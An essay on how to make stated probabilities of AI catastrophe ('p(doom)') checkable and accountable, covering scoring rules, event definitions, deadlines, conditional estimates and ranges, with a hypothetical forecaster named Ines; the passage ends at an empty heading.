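# How to make a stated probability of AI catastrophe checkable and accountable

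## Why a probability of AI catastrophe cannot be scored in the usual way

A catastrophe probability is a person's or group's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a defined catastrophe, most often human extinction, by a stated date. People in the AI industry call it "p(doom)". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it. Published values vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

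The usual way to score forecasters is to wait and compare their forecasts with what happened. Nobody can do that with a probability of AI catastrophe, or at least not in time for the score to be useful.

### The exchange of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The passages quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* contain no percentage.

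The percentage came in a reply from his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, called alignment science. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

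Retellings soon altered the estimate. L'Express attributes the 10% to Coxon. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* attaches a condition to Hubinger's figure, "absent stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown", that is missing from the post as CBS quotes it. It also reports a 70% estimate, on the same condition, from Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gives his deadline as 2030, which is closer to Coxon's "end of the decade". Hubinger's own words are the best authority, and they give a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, with no stated condition. Anyone who wants to hold him to his estimate in 2036 will first have to establish which version is his.

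Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of it might be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock-market debuts, according to Vesti.bg's *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*. Coxon had already denied that it was a stunt.

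Other critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk called the figure a hunch with a percent sign. Some people who give such numbers would accept that description. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

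### How forecasters grade a probability

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain tomorrow is also a credence, but the forecaster makes hundreds of such statements a year, and anyone can later compare them with the actual weather.

The comparison usually measures calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. For example, it rains on about one in ten of the days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain. A scoring rule is a formula that grades each individual probability once the outcome is known. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

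Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten shaky governments a 10% chance of falling within the year, and one falls. Each of the nine forecasts on the survivors scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the forecast on the one that fell scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The total is 0.90 and the average 0.09. Forecasters who had chosen some other probability, the same for all ten governments, would have scored as follows.

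| Probability given to each of the ten events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.090 |
| 20% | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.250 |

If *p* is the stated probability and *f* the share of events that came true, the average score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The forecaster has no control over the first term. The second is zero only when *p* equals *f*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

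A record of ten forecasts can hardly tell a true chance of 10% apart from one of 20%. Assuming the governments fall independently of one another, exactly one of the ten would fall about 39% of the time if each had a 10% chance, and about 27% of the time if each had a 20% chance. Useful track records contain hundreds of questions.

### One event, a late answer and nobody to mark it

A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, tells an interviewer that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, which for now we can take to mean extinction. A rival puts the chance at 0.1%.

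Their forecasts concern a single event, so there is no frequency of events to compare with Ines's 10%. If humanity survives past the deadline, Ines scores 0.01 and the rival 0.000001. The rival's lower score is better, but it is weak evidence about who judged better, since Ines gave survival a 90% chance. Someone who had found the two equally credible beforehand should now favour the rival by about 53 to 47.

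We will also learn the answer late. Hubinger's deadline is in 2036, and some of the surveys people quote use 2100. By then, governments and companies will have done whatever they were going to do about the risk.

Extinction adds a difficulty that other slow forecasts do not have. If it happens, nobody is left to record Ines's 0.81, so scores are recorded only if it doesn't happen. If the true probability is *q* and Ines's stated probability is *p*, her expected score on the record is (1 − *q*) × *p*², which is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever *q* may be. She therefore does best by saying that extinction won't happen, even though the same formula rewards honest forecasts about governments. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave people to score the forecast, so this difficulty would go away, but the problems of the single event and the long wait would remain.

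The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades measuring how well people forecast, recommends tying a vague prediction to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

### Checkable and accountable

People who ask for better catastrophe probabilities tend to confuse checkability with accountability. A claim is checkable if an outsider can test some part of it. A speaker is accountable if he or she faces consequences for being wrong, being vague, or silently changing the claim. Someone can post checkable predictions from an anonymous account on a forecasting site without being accountable, because they can abandon the account when the predictions fail. A minister can stake her career on a promise that things will improve,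 but that promise is too vague for anyone to check.

Hubinger's post is partly checkable. The event and the deadline are clear, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic has published a credible plan for aligning superintelligence. The probability is less clear, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 95%.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity was due to vest, according to the Free Press Journal. That is a real cost and some evidence that he is sincere. But the cost came from speaking out and would have been the same whether he was right or wrong, so it doesn't hold him accountable for the forecast's accuracy. Forecasters in general seldom face consequences for their mistakes. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose Newtonian method did not work especially well but who prospered by advertising his better predictions. Someone who says 10% this year and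 3% next year without explaining the change faces no consequences unless somebody kept a record of the first number.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that catastrophe probabilities lack any foundation. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, but not to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. They reposted the essay in 2026, when such numbers had far more public attention, and judged the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

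Narayanan and Kapoor begin from a principle of liberal democracy: a government needs a better reason for restricting its citizens than a disputed belief that a reasonable person could refuse to share. For example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens particular firms and users, and owes them an explanation. If the reason is a probability, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI catastrophe.

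The inductive way starts from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the record of similar drivers, the reference class. Choosing a class always involves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor put forecasts on a spectrum according to how much that choice affects the estimate: hardly at all for a coin toss, perhaps 20% either way for car accidents, and a good deal for politics. Tetlock defends reference classes even for politics. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation or as a state withdrawing from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but they place AI extinction far beyond anything Tetlock had in mind. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for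 it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

A deductive estimate of probability starts from a trusted model. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an impact's energy to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to impacts far larger than any on record. The unknowns about AI concern technical progress and politics, for which no comparable law exists. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it does not address whether humans would lose control of AI.

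That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor examine the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-term questions) gave probabilities and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them gave more than 1%, and another quarter gave figures too small to tell from zero on a graph of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor were more troubled by the written rationales than by the spread, because they found almost no quantitative models in them and mostly the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

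A good record on elections is a reason to trust a forecaster's next election forecast, even an unexplained one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is no reason to trust the same person's probability that aliens will land within the year, and that AI extinction is about as remote from the questions on which forecasters earned their records. They also argue that a record cannot reveal someone who exaggerates very small risks. For example, two forecasters, F and G, might predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same except when it is below 1%, when G says 1%. F is the better forecaster, but a 95% chance of seeing F score better would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule (which grades by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) and a trillion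 under the Brier score.

Those totals are so large largely because F and G answer different sets of questions, which lets luck outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and the requirement drops to roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under either rule. No human forecaster answers that many, so the point still holds, though by a narrower margin than with a trillion.

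Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this but argue that it doesn't solve the problems of the missing reference class or the tiny probabilities. They also doubt that it will work for AI risk, because effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth and the tournament's published medians now give everyone an obvious answer to copy.

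Averaging many forecasts does not help if the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do. People who become AI researchers tend to believe already that AI will change the world. In the AI safety community, giving a high number can be a way to show commitment, and the forecasting community overlaps with people who worry about extinction for other reasons. The logarithmic scoring rule can also push estimates up. A forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the top of their range. This incentive applies to rare events that people survive. After extinction nobody would be left to score the forecast, so the scores that do get recorded favour low numbers.

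### Replies

If no method supports an estimate of 10%, none supports 0.1% either, so someone who moves from "your figure is a guess" to "the risk is negligible" is also guessing. Bias can also push estimates down. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private. He is only one insider, and he is advocating for a cause, but if he is right, some published estimates are too low.

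In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he could not tell how worried he ought to be, and with stakes this high he wanted more people working on the question. He reckons that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, since that is about a thousandth of the world's population, but the 0.1% is as hard to check as Ines's 10%. The argument also makes a better case for cheap research than for costly restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not prepare for alien invasions, though nobody can put a reliable number on those either, so not knowing how likely a danger is does not by itself justify spending public money on it.

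The other reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states one. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. On a plain weighing of costs and benefits, the measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, because 0.002 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1. A government that rejects it for lack of a reliable estimate has acted as though the probability were below 0.2%. Comparisons also imply probabilities. Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any guess a wild one but considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which implies that his probability for AI doom is well below his probability for nuclear holocaust.

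This reply proves less than it may seem to. A decision shows only whether the decider's credence is above or below a threshold, and only if the decider weighs costs against benefits and agrees about what the measure would achieve. A government may refuse because the costs would fall unfairly on a few people, or because it doubts the measure would work. Still, thresholds show when the quality of the estimate matters. At a threshold of 0.2%, at least three-quarters of the tournament's AI experts and more than half of its superforecasters would back the measure, and whether the true figure is 1% or 12% makes little difference to the decision. If the measure cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 2%. The typical AI expert would then back it and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters would oppose it, and a government that sided with either group would be relying on exactly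 the sort of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor say it cannot justify.

Their argument is therefore strongest where the policy is expensive and the estimates straddle the threshold. In those cases, a forecaster who wants to be heard has to offer more than a number. The proposed practices start with stating the event, the deadline and the conditions the number refers to. Yudkowsky himself objects to the bare number partly because it leaves these out. Ines can then give a range around her 10% to show how firmly she holds it, and publish the chain of conditional steps that leads to it. Some sceptics want this too; Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining the pathways and assumptions behind precise-looking claims of catastrophe. She can also say in advance what evidence would change the steps, and link them to forecasts that resolve sooner, including forecasts of smaller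 harms that would leave people alive to check them. She can record every change and her reason for it in a dated public log. A reader who comes across someone else's number can ask for the same things in the same order.

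## Stating the event, the deadline and the conditions

### What counts as a catastrophe

People use "doom" to mean the death of everyone, the death of a large part of humanity, the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people survive but AI systems run the world. These events have very different probabilities. Researchers who survey forecasters have had to write definitions that an outsider could apply, and these definitions differ between surveys.

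For extinction, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked for the probability that the human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate, or fairly direct, cause. Because the threshold is 5,000 instead of zero, the event would still count if a few people survived in a bunker.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate about extinction or unrecoverable collapse between people worried about AI and sceptics. Collapse meant that annual world output stayed under $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or that the population stayed under a million, for at least a million years. The definition made clear what the participants were debating, but nobody could confirm a collapse until a million years had passed.

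FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start die within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths.

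Permanent loss of human control is the hardest of the four to define. AI systems could gain power through trade, negotiation and alliances with governments while the economy grew and few people died. People would disagree about whether that was tolerable or the end of humanity's prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future, which also covers a world where people gladly leave decisions to AI advisers. The institute acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

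Four invented outcomes show how far the definitions diverge.

| Outcome | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Over 10% dead within five years | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that nobody controls kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People use AI to design a plague, and the 500,000 survivors never recover | No | Yes | Yes | No |
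| AI-designed weapons kill two billion people, and the rest rebuild | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI systems take over for good, but few people die | No | No | No | Yes |

The choice of event can change an estimate several times over. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, but their median for AI killing more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 was 12%. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%.

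"Catastrophic" can also describe a much smaller event. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, and a million deaths or $100 billion in damage was enough to count as catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. LEAP treats $100 billion in damage as a major harm event, far short of a catastrophe. A headline that put the MIT experts' 10% next to Ines's 10% would compare events that differ in size by a factor of hundreds.

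A definition also needs a rule about which causes count. Some 60 million people die every year, so nearly 4% of humanity dies in any five-year period even without a catastrophe. LEAP's AI question accordingly counts only a catastrophe that AI directly causes. But forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether AI directly caused a nuclear war that followed a false report of a missile attack from a faulty AI warning system.

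LEAP's results show the same difficulty. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Forecasters who attributed more of the total to AI argued that AI would be so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the routes that don't involve AI to be substantial risks. Some of this disagreement may be about how to assign blame rather than what will happen.

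### How the deadline changes the number

A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 is far more alarming than a 10% chance by 2100. Converting estimates with different deadlines into yearly rates makes them easier to compare.

Suppose that in each year, if the catastrophe has not already happened, the chance of it happening is *r*. The chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 1% a year for 25 years, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 25%, and at 5% a year it would give an impossible 125%. These totals are too high because they count the risk in years after the catastrophe has already happened.

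Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used this formula for natural pandemics. They counted four in the past hundred years, took that as a 4% yearly rate, and got a 33.5% chance of another within ten years. Their own forecasts were lower, averaging 22%.

The formula also converts a cumulative probability into an annual one. A 10% chance over 25 years is about 0.42% a year. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is more than 1% a year, which would add up to more than 23% if it continued for 25 years. So a person who says 10% by 2050 is much less worried than Hubinger. The gap is even larger if that person's 10% includes catastrophes that some people survive, because Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone.

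We have little reason to expect the yearly risk of AI catastrophe to be constant. It might be low until someone builds a dangerous system, high for a few years, then low again if people learn to control such systems. Yearly rates are useful for comparing forecasts with different deadlines, but a forecaster should not start from one unless she believes the risk is steady.

### What the number is conditional on

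A conditional probability applies only if something else happens. For example, a patient's chance of dying in surgery applies only if they have the surgery. Probabilities of AI catastrophe are often conditional on assumptions about whether anyone builds advanced AI, how fast AI progresses, or what governments and companies do about it, but people often don't state these assumptions.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds advanced AI by 2050. If someone does, she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe by the same date, and if nobody does, she thinks there is a 0.5% chance that weaker AI causes one. Her unconditional probability, which allows for both possibilities, is the average of the two weighted by how likely each is:

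0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 8.3%

Quoting her 20% without the condition more than doubles her unconditional estimate. The gap between conditional and unconditional estimates shrinks as advanced AI becomes more likely. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If the chance of such AI is 90%, a conditional estimate of 20% implies an unconditional one of at least 18%. The condition matters most for forecasts with early deadlines and for people who seriously doubt that anyone will build such systems.

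LEAP's ninth wave made the pace of progress an explicit condition. In its slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI will kill more than 10% of people within five years:

| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
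|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. The ratio is five for 2050 and 2100 but more than twelve for 2030. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the rapid column implies a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year after that, so the typical expert does not seem to think the annual risk is constant.

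To turn the table into an unconditional estimate, we need the probability of each scenario. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance, and treated slow progress as the only alternative, would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100. The experts' answers do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with slow progress might differ in other ways that affect the risk, such as having stricter laws or a weaker economy.

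LEAP did not tell forecasters what policies to assume. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and their estimates already include that response. The MIT researchers instead asked for estimates under two scenarios, business as usual, where nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and companies make cost-effective efforts. The experts thought these efforts would help, but even with them gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and all 24 more than 5%.

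### Yudkowsky's objection to "p(doom)"

L'Express credits Yudkowsky with spreading the term "p(doom)", but he blames other people for inventing it and wishes they would stop exchanging these numbers. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his argument. He compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign, says that most people lack the training in calibration to state it meaningfully, and doubts that forcing rough intuitions into numbers is good for one's thinking. He also objects that the number leaves out what people might do about the danger, and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world.

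A forecast should state its conditions because two forecasters could both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 2% while expecting different things from governments. One might think that advanced AI is fairly safe and that nobody will restrict it or needs to. The other might think that unrestricted AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but be 96% sure that governments will remove the danger, which leaves 4% of 50%, or 2%. The first would oppose a strict treaty as a waste of money, while the second is counting on one and would raise her estimate to 50% if she stopped expecting governments to act.

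Yudkowsky suggests instead asking people for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answers would distinguish the two forecasters, because the first would say that no policy is needed.

One commenter on the post asked whose policy Yudkowsky's question referred to, since a treaty, a national regulation and an agreement among laboratories are very different things. The same commenter worried that asking for a single sufficient policy would favour dramatic measures over several modest ones that work together, though another replied that a package of measures can count as one policy. A third pointed out that any policy leaves some probability of extinction, and that Yudkowsky had not said whether the policy should bring it down to 50%, 10% or 1%.

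The last criticism seems to me decisive against replacing the number altogether, because anyone who answers Yudkowsky's question carefully ends up needing a probability. But it doesn't justify giving the number on its own. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post, refuses to give his because he says asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

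The main argument for keeping the bare number is convenience. Most people who discuss the subject already have a rough figure in mind, while the minimum policy takes work to figure out. Numbers are also clearer than words such as "probably", which people use to mean different things. And a bare number can reveal very large disagreements. In the tournament, changing the event from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity multiplied the medians by about four to six. Estimates of 0.1% and 50% differ by a factor of 500, so the people who gave them almost certainly disagree about the danger itself and not just about definitions. But definitions alone might explain the gap between 5% and 20%.

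### The sentence Ines should publish

Ines's 10% has stood for extinction until now. Suppose that when the interviewer presses her, she explains that she means AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before the end of 2050. Forecasters call a question resolvable if it has a deadline and written criteria by which an outsider can say yes or no. To make hers resolvable, and to state its conditions, she could publish this:

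> As of October 2026, I think there is a 10% chance that, within some five-year period ending by 31 December 2050, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. This estimate allows for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI, and for the pace of progress and the policies I expect.

Under the wording about the five-year period, the answer is no if a war that AI starts in 2049 has killed 6% of humanity by the end of 2050 and 12% by 2052. Ines still needs to add a note defining "directly cause". She might count deaths from AI systems acting against their operators' wishes and from weapons that people could not have made without AI, and exclude wars in which an AI error was one cause among several. People could still argue about particular cases, but she would have committed to a rule before knowing which answer would suit her.

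The last part of the sentence makes the estimate unconditional. Ines could instead have published a conditional estimate, such as the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, which the LessWrong post recommends separating from the overall risk. One commenter objected that people would quote the conditional figure as the overall one. Retellings of Hubinger's post changed his deadline and added a condition, which suggests the commenter is right to worry. So Ines should give the unconditional figure first, then any conditional ones. To answer Yudkowsky, she should include an estimate that assumes a specific policy, such as a treaty limiting the training of the most powerful models, and say so if she thinks the treaty would make little difference.

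We can now compare Ines's 10% with the answers of the LEAP experts, who were asked about nearly the same event and the same deadline. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Unless that expert thinks some intermediate pace is more dangerous than rapid progress, their overall probability is at most 5%, so Ines's is at least twice as high. Without the deadline and conditions, a reader might have matched her 10% with the panel's 10%, which is for 2100 and assumes rapid progress, and concluded that she agreed with the typical expert.

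## Giving a range instead of a single number

Ines has now said what event she means and by when, but her 10% does not show how confident she is in that estimate. Many people deal with this by giving a range, such as Dario Amodei's well-known 10% to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes him as giving those odds that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

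In the quotation, Amodei does not explain what the two ends mean. He might expect to settle somewhere between them after more thought. He might think 10% is right if governments act and 25% if they don't. He might be reporting what his colleagues believe, or he might think the evidence is too thin to favour any figure between the two. An outsider would check each of these claims differently. If Ines said "5% to 25%", she could mean any of the following.

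| Meaning of the range | What "5% to 25%" would claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Low resilience | Her figure today is 10%, but more evidence or thought could easily move it to 5% or 25% | The figures she publishes later |
| Different scenarios | 5% if AI progress is slow, 25% if it is rapid | Which scenario came about, and whether she then used the figure that goes with it |
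| Disagreement between people | The middle half of some group gave answers between 5% and 25% | Who answered, what the question was, and whether a new survey gives similar results |
| Imprecise credence | The evidence rules out figures outside the range and favours none inside it | Whether her decisions make sense for at least one figure in the range |

### Scenarios and surveys

A forecaster can turn a range across scenarios into a single number by saying how likely each scenario is, as with LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress. If she doesn't, the range leaves out her opinion on which scenario to expect, and that may be most of what she and her critics disagree about.

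*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios and not as point estimates to optimise around. Language models drafted the report under human direction. It follows the example of military planners, who prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. That works well for contingency plans, which cost little, but a government dividing a budget between scenarios still needs some idea of their probabilities.

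A well-known example of a range of different people's estimates comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest survey took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. The political commentator Richard Hanania gives its quartiles for extinction or similarly extreme disempowerment as 1%, 10% and 25%. So about a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, about half gave 10% or less, and about a quarter gave 25% or more. Some answers were as high as 100%.

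According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts got these answers by sending invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, compared with a median of 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. The survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The 2023 survey question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), also sets no deadline, so its 10% is not comparable with Ines's 10% by 2050.

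The gap between 1% and 25% measures how much the researchers disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Two panels could both average 10%. On the first, everyone says 10% but would change their answer after an afternoon's reading. On the second, half say 1%, half say 19%, and nobody would change their answer. The first panel has no spread, but its members are much less sure of their estimates.

Hanania concludes from the real survey that the field can't agree on anything, and asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. More information may not help much, because Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk.

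The spread also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard University, who had chosen to attend, a version of the question, and their mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. A narrow spread can mislead too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question and warns that their answers are not independent judgments, since they probably echo published polls of experts. Any agreement among the models therefore adds little evidence beyond those polls.

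### Two people who both say 10%

A probability is more resilient the less the person who holds it expects it to change after more evidence or thought. This is easiest to see with an event that can happen repeatedly.

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both think a rocket's next launch has a 10% chance of failing, but the veteran has watched many launches and the newcomer has little to go on. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown failure rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each observed failure adds 1 to *a* while each success adds 1 to *b*. The newcomer's belief is Beta(1, 9) and the veteran's is Beta(10, 90), so both average 10%. This is roughly as if the newcomer had seen one failure in ten launches and the veteran had seen ten in a hundred.

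If the next launch fails, the newcomer's estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%, and the veteran's to 11/101, or 11%. If it succeeds, their estimates fall to 9.1% and 9.9%. The newcomer is 90% sure that the true failure rate is between 0.6% and 28%, and the veteran that it is between about 6% and 15%.

These ranges make no difference to a single bet. A ticket that pays $100 if the next launch fails is worth $10 to both of them, because each has to average over every failure rate they consider possible, and both averages are 10%.

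They do affect whether it is worth finding out more. Suppose a $15 million repair would prevent a loss of $100 million if a later launch failed. At 10% the expected loss is $10 million, so neither person would order the repair today. But the newcomer has a 10% chance of seeing the next launch fail and raising their estimate to 18%, at which point the repair would save an expected $3.2 million. Waiting to see that launch is therefore worth about $320,000 to the newcomer and nothing to the veteran, who would refuse the repair either way.

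A commenter on *Credal resilience*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, points out that the idea is easy to describe using repeatable processes but matters most for one-off events, such as an AI catastrophe. For Ines, low resilience means that safety tests, smaller accidents or a good argument could shift her 10% a long way.

### Why Lewis prefers a precise number with its resilience

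People who feel unsure of a figure tend to make it vague, saying "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely". Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argued that this loses information without telling the listener how unsure the speaker is. A listener can't tell whether "roughly 10%" rules out 30%. Rounding also causes errors in later calculations. Someone who rounds the risk of a famine from 12% to 10% understates the expected benefit of preventing it by a sixth.

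One reply Lewis considers is that the extra digit is only noise. He cites studies of forecasting records in which sorting probabilities into seven bins worsened the Brier scores of even mediocre forecasters. Rounding to the nearest ten points measurably hurt superforecasters, although rounding to the nearest five did not. Rounding to the nearest ten did not measurably hurt ordinary forecasters, but Lewis suspects it hurt them too, by an amount too small to detect.

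The other reply is that nobody should trust a decision that would change if the probability were 12% instead of 10%. Lewis agrees that such a decision calls for more work on the estimate. But if there is no time for that work, or it leaves the forecaster just as unsure, the unrounded figure is still her best guess.

Lewis suggests giving a precise number and a separate estimate of how far it might move, such as 12% with an expected shift of six points after another five hours' work. Some readers objected that the public would take "12%" as a sign of expertise, whatever followed it. Lewis accepts that sacrificing precision is sometimes better, but would take more trouble to be precise when the stakes are high.

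The argument for using numbers instead of vague words seems right to me for AI catastrophe, but the argument for more precise numbers is weaker. The evidence about rounding comes from questions where forecasts could be scored, and nobody has shown that anyone can tell a 10% chance of AI catastrophe from a 12% one. Ines loses little by saying 10%, provided she also says how much her estimate might change.

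### Declining to pick a number

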